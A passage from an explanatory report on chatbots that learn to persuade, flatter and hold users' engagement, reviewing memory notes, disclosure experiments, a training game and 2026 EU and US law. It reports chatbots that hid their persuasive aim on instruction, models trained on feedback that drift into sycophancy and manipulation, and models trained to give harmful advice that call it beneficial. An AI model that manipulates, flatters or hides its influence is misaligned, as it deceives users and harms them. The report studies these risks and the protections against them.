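Companies also limit what their chatbots remember. OpenAI tells users that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless they ask. The saved notes that Dash and colleagues examined don't fit this description well. Roughly 140 of them held specially protected data, and users had not asked for at least some 60 of these, even assuming that every explicit request the researchers found was for such data. That number is uncertain because the labelling was imperfect, and OpenAI has since changed its memory system.

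Privacy law gives users some rights over these notes. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, explain that the notes are usually stored in something like a conventional database, where a company can find and correct them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected. California's privacy law also gives a right to correction, and it treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information. A note that Ruth "responds well to encouragement" could therefore count as personal information, even though she never said so.

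A right to accuracy does little to prevent manipulation, though, because a true note about someone's weakness is more useful to a manipulator than a false one. Deletion protects people more, but the benefit may be modest. Stored profiles made several models more likely to agree with their users, but in the trials with people, memory had only small effects on attachment and none on perceived helpfulness.

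### Disclosing the intent to persuade

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does almost nothing to protect them from persuasion. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot argued for a policy on one of 60 issues, all of which had produced fairly large shifts in opinion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to do so.

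The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. One saw no label. Another saw a card before the conversation and a banner throughout, both labeling the content as AI-generated. The third saw the same card and banner, but the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot had no information about which group each participant was in.

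| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label added no new information, since at least 98% of each group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. People who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also sent slightly more messages, so they didn't simply leave early.

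It isn't clear which part of the disclosure worked. Learning that a campaign had told its chatbot to hide something may make people more suspicious than learning that the campaign wanted to persuade them. The effect may wear off as people get used to such notices, and it depends on the campaign telling the truth.

A more basic problem with learned influence is that there may be no instruction to disclose. If a chatbot flatters Ruth because flattery got clicks, its only instruction could be "be helpful". The company could instead tell her that it trained the model partly on users' ratings, or chose it because more people came back. Nobody has tested whether a notice like that would make people more careful.

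### Teaching people how models learn

Another approach is to teach people how training shapes a chatbot's replies. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built a game called LLMimic in which the player acts as a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and then pick the response a reward model would rate highest. A score shows how well they are learning.

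The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Participants then talked with one of three persuasive chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another tried to get money without giving a good reason, and the third recommended hotels while favouring certain ones.

People who played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the video group. If half the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been. The evidence is weak because the plausible reduction in odds ranges from almost zero to about 65%. The persuasion attempt came soon after the lesson, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts.

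The players also seemed less likely to donate to the charity, so resistance isn't always good for people. The game included examples of emotional appeals and personalisation, so some of the benefit may have come from recognising these tactics rather than from understanding how models learn.

Users can also undermine protections that depend on them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* points to evidence that people push chatbots to validate them, and concludes that giving users options probably won't be enough without changes to the models. Someone who enjoys a flattering chatbot has little reason to look for a setting that makes it more critical.

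### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) also tells models to respect people's ties to the real world and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. In OpenAI's own products, personalisation may not override any principle that the document ranks above a guideline. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models to observe the same limit, but doesn't require it.

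Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend who cares about the user would be. It says Claude shouldn't flatter people or encourage them to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. As a test for manipulation, the constitution says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them.

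That test works only if the model can recognise its own influence. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained to give harmful advice mostly reasoned that the advice was good for the user, so they would have had nothing to disclose. OpenAI's promises have a similar gap. The company says it will never use ChatGPT's standing instructions to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity, but training on clicks could compromise it unintentionally. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and says it treats this as a serious bug.

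Outsiders can check some of this. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, and independent researchers can run their own tests, as De Freitas and colleagues did by saying goodbye to companion apps. But the Model Spec describes only the model, and the product also includes memory. Testing replies also can't show how much weight user ratings had in training, or whether the company chose a version because more users returned to it. To learn that, outsiders have to rely on the company's statements, leaks or legally required disclosure.

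### The law in December 2026

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, contains the broadest ban on manipulation by AI. It forbids subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if they make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made and significant harm is at least reasonably likely. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

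Article 5 bans techniques whose effect is to distort behaviour, as well as those with that objective, so it can apply to manipulation that a chatbot has learned, despite the word "purposefully". In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission accepts that a system can learn to manipulate from its training data or by gaming human feedback, even if its maker didn't intend it. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they clearly support applying Article 5 to learned influence.

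Proving harm would be harder. Ruth would have to show that the chatbot changed her decision, even though she was already thinking of resigning. Ten extra minutes with a companion app probably wouldn't count as significant harm, though millions of users might each lose ten minutes. The second ban's list of vulnerabilities doesn't include loneliness or excessive trust in a chatbot, so the ban might not protect the people a chatbot is most likely to learn to target.

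Article 50 of the same act has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI since August 2026. This requirement applies no matter how a chatbot became persuasive, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that it will do little to reduce persuasion. They propose borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots but require advertisers to name their sponsors and explain how they targeted people.

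California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by violations can sue. These duties apply whether a chatbot's behaviour was designed or learned, but they do little to limit engagement. Legislators removed a requirement in an earlier draft that operators take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage people to use a chatbot more.

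Washington State went further in 2026 with a law that takes effect in January 2027. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent manipulative engagement techniques, such as making users feel guilty for ending a conversation, though this requirement covers only minors. A duty to prevent such techniques suits learned influence better than a ban on designing them, because an operator can't excuse itself by saying that nobody designed the technique.

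The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices without proving that a company meant to deceive anyone. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm. By October 2026 it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, but neither inquiry is a finding that a company broke the law.

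Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* reports their claims that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. If the courts accept that selling an unsafe product as safe is enough to make OpenAI liable, the states won't need to show that anyone designed the harmful replies.

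Lawsuits and inquiries can also reach the company's choice of version, which users can't see or control. A court or the FTC can demand the records of an A/B test, including what the company measured, which versions it rejected and what its staff knew about the winning version.
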